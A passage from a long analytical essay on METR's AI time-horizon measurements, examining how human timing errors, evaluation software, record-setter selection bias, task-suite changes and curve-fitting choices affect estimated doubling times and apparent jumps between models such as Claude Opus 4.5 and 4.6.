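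Some of METR's choices probably cause errors of this kind. For instance, METR leaves out failed human attempts, even though someone who gives up after five hours has shown that the task would take them longer than that. Including these attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. Kwa says METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. METR also uses the geometric mean to average times, and an ordinary mean would give times about 25% longer.

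Witkin argues that the human times are far too long, and blames the way METR found and paid its workers. The HCAST team recruited mainly through METR employees' professional networks and paid $50 to $100 an hour. It also paid bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on each task earned the speed bonus, so most people would have made more money by working slowly. Many also lacked experience with the kind of task they were given. METR found that the people who maintained its own code were 5 to 18 times faster than such workers on problems from that code.

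METR partly agrees, warning that its times probably overestimate what an expert would need because professionals usually know the context of their work. It compares its workers to new hires or freelancers. Dividing every task's time by the same factor, between 5 and 18, would lower all horizons by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. That would matter a great deal for judging which jobs AI can do, but the number of doublings between models would stay the same.

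Witkin replies that the correction would not be the same for every task. Specialists might finish long tasks much faster than METR's workers did, but they could save little time on tasks that take only seconds. METR's recorded times would then be too long mainly for the long tasks, and horizons would be growing more slowly than METR reports. Other errors work in the opposite direction. METR watched recordings of its workers and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the workers spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This makes short tasks look longer than they are and hides some of the growth. ErnestScribbler adds that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest workers, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short. METR's public data can't rule this out.

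Kwa argues that the tasks cover such a wide range, a factor of roughly 10,000, that an error of this kind hardly affects the long-run trend. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. Suppose METR's times are correct for the shortest tasks and become steadily less accurate, until the longest are too long by a factor of 2.3. The true range would then be about 12.1 doublings, and a doubling time of seven months would become about 7.7 months.

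The same error matters more over a short period, because it may affect only one of the two measurements being compared. Kwa relays a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no human timings. If METR's estimates of how long these tasks take humans are systematically too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much growth accelerated in 2025.

Chance alone can make the longest recorded times too high. When times are noisy, the tasks listed as longest will include many whose times were overestimated, and the longest tasks determine the horizons of the strongest models. METR tried to estimate the effect by adding noise to the human times, measuring how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. A simpler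 check, which capped every human time at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

The noise had little effect on the estimates for models released before Opus 4.5. Correcting for it would therefore lower the newest points but barely move the older ones, which would remove part of the apparent acceleration. By METR's central estimate, the rise from any of those older models to Opus 4.6 would shrink by about 0.65 doublings.

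### Software, token limits and cheating

METR has also measured some models twice on identical tasks, which shows how much the test setup matters. In January 2026 it replaced its own evaluation software, Vivaria, with the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. Before switching, METR ran five models on the TH1 tasks with both programs.

| Model | Horizon with Vivaria | Horizon with Inspect | Change in doublings |
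|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | −0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | +0.08 |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | −0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min | +0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min | −0.10 |

All these changes are well inside the confidence intervals, and a typical one is about a third of a doubling, but they have a large effect on the steps between models. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 less than two months apart. With Vivaria, the step between them is 1.24 doublings, about one more than the seven-month trend predicts. With Inspect, it is 0.72, which cuts the excess by half. The step from o3 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 grows instead, from 0.38 doublings with Vivaria to 1.07 with Inspect.

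Part of the difference is luck, because METR made new attempts with each program. But GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates with Vivaria, and METR suspects that Vivaria's prompts and tools suited them slightly better. The gap nearly closed when METR repeated the comparison with three of the models on the larger TH1.1 suite. For instance, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. The change of software therefore probably doesn't explain much of the trend, though on the older suite it could make one release look like a jump and the next look ordinary.

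METR also adapts its setup to each new model. Before the main test, it tries out scaffolds on a small set of development tasks, picks a suitable one, and fixes obvious faults. These adjustments are meant to show each model at its best, but they may help some models more than others. Each attempt also has a limit on time and on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A model that uses many tokens can run out on a task it would otherwise have solved. METR checks whether the token budget was large enough, because a limit that held back one model but not its successor would exaggerate the improvement between them.

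Decisions about cheating affect the longest measured horizons most, because there are so few long tasks. Ruling that a model cheated on one of them can have the same effect as removing a success from the data, and Becker estimated that a single task made a difference of hours to Opus 4.6's horizon.

### Why record-setters look better than they are

METR fits its trend only to models that set a record. A model can set one because it is better than its predecessors or because METR overestimated its time horizon, so the estimates for record-setting models are too high on average. Models whose horizons METR underestimated tend to be left out of the trend, even if they were real improvements.

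Suppose developers release a new model every three months, and true horizons grow smoothly, doubling every six months. Suppose also that the measurement errors average zero.

| Month | True horizon | Error in doublings | Measured horizon | Sets a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 min | 0 | 60 min | yes |
| 3 | 85 min | +0.6 | 129 min | yes |
| 6 | 120 min | −0.3 | 97 min | no |
| 9 | 170 min | −0.6 | 112 min | no |
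| 12 | 240 min | +0.5 | 339 min | yes |
| 15 | 339 min | −0.2 | 295 min | no |

Each model is better than the one before, but only three of the six enter the trend. The record more than doubles in the first three months, stays at 129 minutes for the next nine, and then rises to 339 minutes with a single release. This looks like a plateau followed by a jump, even though true growth is smooth.

Allowing for the time between records only partly removes the false appearance of jumps. The rise at month 12 is 1.4 doublings in nine months, slightly less than the 1.5 that the true trend predicts. The rise at month 3 still looks like a jump because it is 1.1 doublings where the trend predicts 0.5, and measurement error accounts for the entire difference.

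In the real data, 17 of the 33 models on TH1 set records, as did 11 of the 14 on TH1.1. The share is higher on TH1.1 partly because METR left out many weaker models. Some models set records by small margins. Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10 or 20% above the previous best, but that difference determines whether the model counts towards the trend.

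The bias also grows as measurements become noisier. If errors double in size near the top of the suite, record-setting measurements will overshoot by about twice as much, and the trend line will steepen even though growth has not changed. Opus 4.6 set its record near the top of the suite, with an interval nearly twice as wide as usual for earlier models. Fitting the trend to all models near the frontier, including those that narrowly missed a record, would reduce the bias because the downward errors would stay in the data.

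## What happens when the same models are measured on different tasks

In January 2026 METR remeasured the horizons of existing models on a different set of tasks. Because the models were the same, any change in their horizons came from the tasks, the software that ran them, or luck. METR attributes most of the change to tasks and luck, and only a small share to software. This is a natural experiment on task mix, because a jump that reflects a real difference between two models should still appear when the tasks change.

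METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which took the suite from 170 to 228. It also revised 53 of the tasks it kept: 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human time, and 13 both. METR usually removed or revised a task because its instructions were confusing, its scoring program was faulty, or it was easy to cheat on. Only 102 tasks, less than half of the new suite (TH1.1), stayed unchanged. All the added tasks came from HCAST. TH1.1 has 157 HCAST tasks, five from RE-Bench and 66 that take less than a minute, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

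The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* explains how METR got one of the other times. None of the people METR hired to time the contributor's task completed it, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor recruited. The tester and the contributor both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor is sure that both were honest, but points out that METR's data list 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 hours for the hard one.

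### How far each model moved

METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, seven of which are shown in the table. The TH1 figures are the ones METR gave in January, which differ by a few minutes from those it first published.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% | −0.63 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% | −1.24 |
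| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% | +0.10 |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% | +0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% | +0.15 |

Most of these changes are well within the original confidence intervals. The exception is the November version of GPT-4, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes is just below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. A change in software can't explain the drop in the March version's horizon, because METR ran that version with the old program both times.

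These January figures predate METR's correction of 3 March. The fitting procedure had included a penalty that made every model's curve too shallow. METR found that this tended to shorten the horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones, so the figures somewhat exaggerate growth. If METR used the same penalty for both suites, much of the distortion cancels out when comparing them.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A model's horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. If the new two-hour tasks are easier for AI than the old ones, a model that passed half of the old ones will pass more than half of the new ones, and its horizon will rise. The new pool can't be uniformly easier or harder, since GPT-4's horizon fell while GPT-5's rose. This could happen if the new tasks of a few minutes are harder for AI than the old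 ones and the new tasks of an hour or more are easier. METR had no rigid criteria for choosing tasks, so it regards such a shift as a natural result of updating the suite. It considers TH1.1 an improvement but accepts that the new suite measures a slightly different quantity.

### The same growth, divided differently among releases

The step between two models changes when the new tasks change their measured horizons by different factors. The step from o3 to GPT-5 was 0.55 doublings on TH1 and 0.82 on TH1.1. The table compares the record-setting steps of 2025 for which METR's January figures include both suites.

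| Step | Months apart | TH1 | TH1.1 | Predicted at 7 months | Predicted at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 1.7 | 0.75 | 1.01 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 3.7 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.6 | 1.07 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.0 | 2.37 | 2.42 | 1.28 | 2.49 |

On the old tasks, GPT-5 landed almost exactly on the seven-month trend, and Opus 4.5 was about half a doubling above it. On the new tasks, Opus 4.5 is close to the trend and GPT-5 is 0.3 doublings above it. The Opus 4.5 jump measured in late 2025 mostly disappeared with the new tasks two months later, so a cause specific to that model, such as how Anthropic trained it, would have had little left to explain.

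The step to o3 is larger than the seven-month trend predicts on both suites, by half a doubling on TH1 and three quarters of a doubling on TH1.1. It is the best candidate for a jump among the three, though it is smaller than the 1.4 doublings that measurement error could produce. The older step from the March version of GPT-4 to the November version was 0.65 doublings on TH1 but is close to zero on TH1.1.

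Over the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, horizons grew by 2.37 doublings on one suite and 2.42 on the other, both close to what a trend of one doubling every 3.6 months predicts. Changing the tasks changed how much of that growth came with each release, but hardly changed the total.

### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

Single steps are so unstable partly because few tasks cover the relevant range. *How to game the METR plot* counted 14 tasks between one and four hours long for the leading models of 2025. That range spans two doublings, so there were about seven tasks per doubling. Each additional task a model solves therefore lengthens its horizon by roughly a seventh of a doubling, or 10%, and two tasks lengthen it by 22%. On the trend of one doubling every seven months, each task corresponds to about a month of progress.

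Overall scores give a similar figure. One commenter on the post put the average score at 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Opus 4.5. The five-point gain from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 is equivalent to eight or nine of the suite's 170 tasks, and it doubled the horizon.

Gaps between task lengths can make steady improvement look like a jump. For example, a suite might have many one-hour tasks and many eight-hour tasks but none in between. A model that passes all the one-hour tasks and fails all the eight-hour ones has a horizon somewhere in the gap, and a fitted curve might put it near the middle of the gap on a logarithmic scale, at 2.8 hours. Later models could improve for months without any change in their results. When one passes half of the eight-hour tasks, the measured horizon rises to eight hours, a jump of 1.5 doublings in a single release.

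Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results show how a few tasks can lower a measured horizon. The model succeeded on almost 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, which suggests a horizon of more than an hour. METR's original estimate was 59 minutes, because the model failed all six tasks between two and four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and the post's author suspects that in early 2025 developers were cautious about training models to hack. If so, a later model's horizon could be much longer just because its developer had become less cautious.

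Another commenter compared the success rates of Opus 4.5 with those of earlier Claude models, one range of task lengths at a time. Opus 4.5 was about a month ahead of the trend on tasks of two to four hours, on trend for tasks of four to eight hours, and about three months ahead on tasks of eight to sixteen hours. The commenter judged it one or two months ahead overall, compared with 4.5 months based on its published horizon, and attributed much of the difference to the fitted curve. The commenter made the comparison by eye, but the TH1.1 measurement a month later agrees with it fairly well.

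Adding tasks reduces the uncertainty that comes from having too few of them. When the number of long tasks more than doubled, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But more tasks can't correct errors in the human times.

### Could developers train for the test?

*How to game the METR plot* also argues that developers could lengthen a model's horizon without making it much more capable in general. HCAST's public documentation describes the subject of each task, and most of the tasks about 1.5 to 3.5 hours long are cybersecurity contests or machine learning engineering. A developer could generate practice problems on these subjects or buy them from a data vendor. Because there are so few tasks of this length, modest gains on these two subjects would look like a large gain in horizon. The post doesn't accuse anyone of doing this deliberately,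 but developers have commercial reasons to train on the same subjects, and OpenAI has said that it targets such skills in its Codex models.

TH1.1 provides a partial test. If GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 owed their long horizons to practice on problems very similar to a few TH1 tasks, their horizons should have fallen when METR added 73 other tasks, but both rose. This is evidence against narrow overfitting. It doesn't rule out the broader form of the argument, because the new tasks also come from HCAST and cover the same kinds of work, so training aimed at those subjects would help on both suites.

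The main reply in the discussion of the post was that the evidence for exponential growth comes from six years of models, and from similar trends in other datasets, rather than from 14 tasks. The horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 were measured on tasks that take people seconds, so cybersecurity contests in 2025 don't affect them. A critic answered that the industry has changed so much in the past few years that a six-year trend is a poor guide to the current pace, which is what people most want to know. Both points are sound, because the longer record supports the claim that horizons have grown exponentially, and only the recent models provide evidence that growth has sped up.

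The HCAST contributor also considered whether later models may have seen some of the tasks in training. Each new model has more recent training data than the last, so leaked tasks would make growth look faster than it is. The contributor's own task dates from April 2024, about when the trend appears to steepen. To test the effect, the contributor refitted the trend using only the HCAST tasks that METR had kept fully private, plus the very short SWAA tasks. The projected date for month-long tasks became half a year later on the trend for all models, and two years later on the trend since GPT-4o.

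Restricting the analysis to private tasks slowed the recent trend more than the long one, which either leaked tasks or noise could explain. One of the original study's authors replied that only 32 of the 170 tasks were private, which makes the error bars about 2.3 times as wide. Without the SWAA tasks, no model before GPT-4 has a usable horizon, which cuts the period to a third and triples the error in the slope. Together, these two effects make the error nearly seven times as large as the original. A fit to the private HCAST tasks alone, using models from 2024 and 2025, gave a range of early 2026 to mid-2047 for when agents would reach month-long tasks. With SWAA and RE-Bench included, the doubling time was roughly eight months, close to the published seven.

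The contributor also left out every task with an estimated human time, and the trend barely changed. This may be because models in early 2025 failed nearly all of those tasks, so the tasks' exact lengths didn't matter. The contributor warned that this might not hold for stronger models, for which errors in the estimates could distort the apparent speed-up, as Cunningham also cautioned.

### Doubling times on the two suites

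METR calculated the doubling time on each suite for three periods. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which METR did not give for the period since 2024.

| Models included | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year, TH1 | Growth per year, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, from 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6 times | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 4.6 times | 6.9 times |
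| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10 times | 17 times |

The agreement over the whole record is less impressive than it looks, because both fits use the TH1 horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and these early models strongly influence the slope of a six-year line. The new tasks did make the record look more bent. METR notes that the points fit a straight line slightly less well with the new horizons, as one would expect when horizons fall for models in the middle of the record and rise for those at the end.

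The new doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, about a fifth shorter than the old one. METR notes that this is within the old confidence interval, but it is close to the lower bound of 129 days. That interval also allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas METR kept 155 of the original 170, many in revised form. The two fits also include somewhat different models, so not all of the difference comes from the tasks.

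The old suite already showed time horizons growing about tenfold a year. It gave a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024, and tenfold annual growth means doubling every 110 days. Some readers still took the update as news that AI was progressing faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post subtitled "Now 10x/Year", called the faster growth estimates the most relevant part of the update.

Horizons grow faster on TH1.1 mostly because the older models have shorter horizons on it. From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, horizons grew by 5.7 doublings on TH1 and 6.5 on TH1.1. About four fifths of the difference comes from GPT-4's shorter horizon on TH1.1, and the rest from Opus 4.5's longer one. The same thing happened in the shorter period, where the horizon of GPT-4o, from May 2024, fell from 9.2 minutes on the old tasks to about 6 on the new ones, both measured with METR's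 old software.

These older models all have horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, the range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. A model with a 15-minute horizon is therefore only slightly more likely to succeed at a task of any given length than one with a 4-minute horizon. A slightly different selection of tasks can also greatly change a horizon in this range, as when the November version of GPT-4's horizon fell by more than half. So the extra acceleration on TH1.1 is weak evidence about how fast AI has improved.

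Longer tasks could cause the same problem again. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why new tasks that take people more than a day should get harder for AI at the same steady rate. If 30-hour and 100-hour tasks were almost equally hard, a model that learned to do the shorter ones would soon do the longer ones too, and its horizon would jump. Kinniment and colleagues have since moved to the longer tasks of TH2, so a jump on that suite would need the same check.

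Differences in task mix can therefore account for any single step in 2025 and for part of the speed-up. On the old suite, TH1, the pace rises from 1.9 doublings per year over the whole record to 3.4 since 2024. On the new suite, TH1.1, it rises from 1.9 to 4.1. The old tasks already showed about two thirds of that larger increase. For the period since 2023, the share is only a little over a third, so the case for a break at that date depends much more on which suite METR used. The pace in 2025 hardly depends on the suite. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, horizons doubled every 115 days on the old tasks and every 113 on the new ones. However, the two suites share many tasks, so comparing them is a weaker check than comparing two independent suites would be.

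## What happens when the same results are refitted

A time horizon is estimated from a fitted curve, so it can change even if nobody reruns a model or edits a task. Several people reanalysed METR's passes and failures in 2026. They used largely the same results, so their horizons differ mainly because of the curves they chose and how they fitted them. A jump that appears with one reasonable curve and disappears with another is weak evidence about the model.

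### The regularization mistake

METR corrected an error of this kind on 3 March 2026. It had meant to choose, for each model, the logistic curve that makes the observed passes and failures most likely. Its program was instead using regularization, a common technique that subtracts a penalty for large parameter values. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, gives the quantity that the program maximised in METR's note on modelling assumptions:

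10 × log-likelihood − β²

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results, and β is the curve's slope. A steeper curve incurs a larger penalty, so the program produced curves slightly shallower than the ones that best fit the results. Regularization is useful when data are scarce, because a few odd results could otherwise produce an extreme slope. But this penalty pulled every slope towards zero, and a slope of zero would mean that long tasks are no harder than short ones. METR's program still includes the penalty, but it now multiplies the log-likelihood by 100,000, so the penalty has no practical effect.

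The penalty applies only to the slope, so the fitted curve still has to reproduce the model's overall success rate. A shallower curve therefore pivots around tasks near the middle of the suite. A strong model passes most of those tasks, so its curve is well above 50% there, and flattening it moves the 50% crossing towards longer tasks. The crossing moves towards shorter tasks for a weak model, whose curve is already below 50% at that point. The table shows the effect of lowering β from 0.60 to 0.57 while the success rate on one-hour tasks stays the same.

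| Success rate on one-hour tasks | 50% horizon at β = 0.60 | 50% horizon at β = 0.57 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.1 min | 11.1 min | −8% |
| 60% | 1 h 36 min | 1 h 38 min | +2% |
| 90% | 12 h 40 min | 14 h 28 min | +14% |

The real results followed this pattern, with reductions of up to 20% for recent models and smaller changes for earlier ones.

The mistake also exaggerated the largest recent step. METR's uncorrected horizons were 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 14.5 hours (870 minutes) for Claude Opus 4.6, a step of 1.44 doublings. Lewis gives the corrected horizons as 293 and 719 minutes, a step of 1.30 doublings, so the penalty accounted for about a tenth of the apparent jump.

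### Other curves through the same results

After the correction, Barry looked for other modelling choices that could matter as much. He found that the logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. It predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but strong models do fail a few. If the curve predicts a 99.9% success rate and the actual rate is 90%, the log-likelihood drops sharply. The best fit is then a shallower curve, which gives those failures a higher probability but also crosses 50% at a longer task length.

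Barry demonstrated the effect by editing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the edit only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Only Opus 4.6 lost much of its 50% horizon in this test, probably because it is closest to the end of the suite, where few longer tasks constrain the curve. With a 9-hour horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 would be about 0.9 doublings instead of 1.3, so nearly a third of the step comes from how the logistic curve handles mistakes on easy tasks.

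Barry then tried about a dozen alternatives. Some keep the logistic curve but change an assumption, for example by giving all models the same slope or capping the success rate at 99.5%. Others use curves that allow more failures on short tasks, or a survival curve that treats failing a task like a death, which Gus Hamilton had already fitted to METR's data. Another group minimises the squared difference between predicted and observed success rates, which gives surprising failures less weight. The most flexible methods, such as splines and rolling averages, don't assume a fixed shape.

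Most of these changes shorten the 50% horizons of recent models, by up to 35%, and lengthen their 80% horizons, by up to 100%. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods give 50% horizons that differ by a factor of about 1.5. A 35% cut would lower its 50% horizon to 7.8 hours, still within the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that Cotra quotes. Weighting all tasks equally, instead of giving less weight to those from large families, changes horizons by less than 10%. Barry concludes that reasonable choices mostly leave the horizons within the published intervals, and that the selection of tasks creates more uncertainty than the analysis does.

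However, the intervals are so wide that an estimate can change a lot and still stay inside them. A 35% reduction is 0.6 doublings, and if it affected only one of two neighbouring models, it could turn an ordinary step into a jump or the reverse.

A stricter test is how well each method predicts results it wasn't fitted to. Barry left out one task family at a time, fitted the curve to a model's other results, and compared its predictions with the results on the missing family. Leaving out whole families matters because tasks within a family are similar, so a model's result on one would indicate its result on another.

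The logistic curve with a single slope for all models made the best predictions. Estimating a separate slope for each model, as METR does, apparently adds more noise than information. METR's program had regularized the slopes by pulling each one towards zero. Barry pulled them towards the average slope instead, and arrived at the single-slope version because predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger. Regularizing the slopes was therefore a sound idea, but zero was the wrong value to pull them towards.

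Barry's figures imply that Opus 4.6 has a horizon of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes with the shared slope. If Opus 4.5 stayed at 293 minutes, the step between them would be about 0.8 doublings, close to the 0.7 expected from a trend that doubles every 3.6 months, but the step would be larger if the horizon of Opus 4.5 also fell. The method with the best predictions therefore gives less support for a jump than METR's headline figures do. The methods' estimates are also much closer once Barry corrects for noise in the human times, with four versions of the curve putting Opus 4.6 between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

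Doubling times change much less than individual horizons. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) used isotonic regression, which requires only that success rates never rise as tasks get longer. The doubling time was 130 days, compared with 121 for the logistic curve. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) used a model that also estimates each task's difficulty, and the doubling time was about 131 days (4.3 months).

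### One curve for human time and difficulty

All of Barry's parametric curves treat each doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption in October 2026 with METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They started from the logistic curve with a shared slope because it was more accurate than METR's original version on 11 of their 12 measures.

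Their simpler model, Model 1, replaces the logarithm of human time with a flexible function of it:

log odds of success = α − β·f(log2(t))

Each AI has its own ability α, while β and f are the same for all of them. The function f converts human time into AI difficulty. If f were a straight line, the model would reduce to the shared-slope logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian use a monotone spline, a chain of cubic curves that join smoothly at four points and never fall. So a longer task never counts as easier on average, but difficulty can rise quickly over one range of lengths and slowly over another. The f scale has no natural units, so they fix its ends at the shortest and longest tasks in the suite.

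Thomas Kwa had already considered a monotone spline in METR's January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, and Barry tried one in March. It predicted no better than the shared-slope curve. Nguyen and Fithian think this is because Barry fitted a separate spline to each AI, and one AI's results are too sparse to determine the spline's shape. A single spline can use the results from all 26 AIs.

Model 1 still assumes that all tasks of the same length are equally hard. Model 2 drops this assumption. It uses item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Each task has its own difficulty θ:

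log odds of success = α − β·θ

θ = f(log2(t)) + family effect + task effect

All tasks in a family share the same family effect. If one family of cybersecurity puzzles is unusually hard for its length, the family effect can account for this, so that each puzzle doesn't count as separate evidence. This replaces METR's rule of weighting tasks by the square root of family size. The task effect covers what is specific to a single task. Both effects average zero, and the model estimates how much they vary at each task length.

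Model 2 also treats an AI's repeated attempts at a task as partly redundant. The AI's true success rate on that task can be higher or lower than expected from its ability and the task's difficulty, and all its attempts share that difference.

Model 2 calculates the success rate for tasks of a given length by averaging over the range of difficulties such tasks could have. The 50% horizon is the length at which a task of average difficulty matches the AI's ability, or f(log2(t)) = α/β. The averaging makes the curve shallower on either side of that point, because some long tasks are easy and some short ones are hard.

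Nguyen and Fithian tested both models by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting the results in each group from a fit to the other four. They scored the predictions in four ways, each under three weightings of the tasks, which gives the 12 measures. Two of the scores measure how well the models predict success rates. The other two measure the accuracy of the 50% and 80% horizons directly, penalising an estimate whenever an AI fails tasks shorter than its estimated horizon or passes longer ones.

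Both models had better average scores than the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from six AIs with METR horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The differences for individual AIs are mostly too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes from combining them. The three curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so the spline gives little new information about the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

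### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The fitted spline explains why the gain is concentrated in those six AIs. Difficulty rises almost steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A straight line can't fit this flat stretch, so it overestimates the difference in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. With the spline, the horizons of the AIs in this range change substantially, and some move outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

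Suppose each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty outside the flat stretch and a fifth of a unit inside it. Going from 3 minutes to 30, inside the stretch, then takes 0.66 units of ability. Going from 30 minutes to five hours, outside it, takes 3.3 units, five times as much. These round numbers are approximate, and the true ratio depends on how flat the stretch is.

With the same numbers, a small gain in ability can look like a jump when the starting horizon is short. If a new model gains a quarter of a unit of ability, a 60-minute horizon rises to only 71 minutes, but a 5-minute horizon more than doubles to 12.

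Nguyen and Fithian check this against success rates, which don't depend on estimating a horizon. At each of seven task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, the AIs with 4-minute and 15-minute horizons have much closer success rates than AIs separated by similar steps elsewhere on the scale. So among models of the GPT-4 era, a horizon increase of nearly two doublings can correspond to a modest improvement across the whole suite.

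Other analyses of METR's tasks find a roughly straight relationship overall. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) combined results on METR's original 170 tasks with results from four other benchmarks and estimated difficulty only from which models passed which tasks. A straight line against the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation in METR's tasks, and each unit of difficulty corresponded to a 2.26-fold increase in human time. Moss saw little curvature in the TH1.1 data and judged a straight line a decent fit. Neither analysis contradicts the flat stretch, because a line can fit well over a range of seconds to 30 hours and still be wrong over four doublings in the middle. But both suggest that the stretch is a local feature of the suite, and the main reason to believe in it is the test on unseen families.

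### The same trend in ability

Leading models crossed the flat stretch, where tasks take humans longer but don't get harder, between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The trend also appears to steepen in this period, so crossing that stretch may be why horizons grew faster in 2024.

Nguyen and Fithian report a result that counts against this. They compared Model 2's abilities directly with METR's published figures, without first converting the abilities into horizons. Abilities have no natural unit, so they chose one constant to stretch the scale and another to shift it, matching the abilities as closely as possible to the logarithms of METR's horizons. The rescaled abilities account for 99.6% of the variation in those logarithms (R² = 0.996). They are visibly closer to METR's figures than Model 2's own horizons are.

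If the horizons being compared are spread fairly evenly over 8 to 14 doublings, an R² of 0.996 implies a typical disagreement of about 0.15 to 0.25 doublings, which is far smaller than the error in any single horizon.

The match isn't guaranteed, because Model 2 converts an ability back into a horizon through the bent function f, and METR's method has no such bend. Nguyen and Fithian's explanation is that the flat stretch is short and an AI's estimated ability depends on its results on every task, so METR's straight line was close enough to correct over the whole suite to give good estimates of ability. But they argue that if f is bent, METR's figure is an ability expressed in minutes and should not be called a time horizon.

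Nguyen and Fithian don't test for a change of pace in 2024, so any conclusion about it is an inference. METR's horizons bend upwards on a logarithmic scale, and the abilities are nearly a straight-line function of the horizons on that scale. Stretching or shifting a scale can't straighten a bend, so ability must have sped up as well. The speed-up in METR's figures therefore probably doesn't come from the flat stretch. Model 2's own horizons, however, do pass through f, so a rapid rise between 2 and 30 minutes on that chart would mean little.

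Both sets of figures also come from the same runs on the same tasks, so a suite that happened to favour recent models would bend the trend in both. Lewis points out that when every AI model attempts every task, the number of tasks it passes nearly determines its estimated ability in statistical models like METR's. This makes close agreement less surprising. The agreement is good evidence that the trend holds when a different curve is fitted, but it is no evidence about whether the trend would hold on different tasks.

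### Whether a jump has a fixed size

Lewis's more basic objection, published in August 2026, is that AI capability, unlike temperature in degrees Celsius, has no scale with equal units. If one person scores six out of ten on a maths test and another scores four, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better. Test scores can rank people or models without showing how far apart they are.

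Equal increases in minutes of human time clearly don't represent equal gains in capability. The horizon rose by 293 minutes from zero to Opus 4.5, then by another 426 minutes from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. If every minute were an equal gain, that one update would have improved AI more than all the progress from the invention of the computer to the end of 2025. Any exponential gives this result, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth combined.

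Measuring growth in doublings is still a choice of scale. Lewis found that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the share of tasks a model passes. The horizon doubles for roughly every six percentage points, or about 14 tasks in a suite of 228. Steady gains in the share of tasks passed therefore appear as exponential growth when the horizon is measured in minutes.

Lewis suggests that the growth may look exponential because of how human time rises with difficulty. Each step in difficulty seems to multiply the time a person needs. For example, a problem that a doctoral student could solve in an exam would take an amateur weeks with the textbooks. Studies of how long people take on test questions support this, since the times are spread roughly evenly around their average on a logarithmic scale. If so, a model that improved at a constant rate would show exponential growth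 when measured in human time. Doublings would then be a more natural unit of progress, although they would still be only roughly equal steps.

The flat stretch is direct evidence for Lewis's objection. Even within one suite, a doubling of the horizon represents a much smaller improvement at 5 minutes than at an hour.

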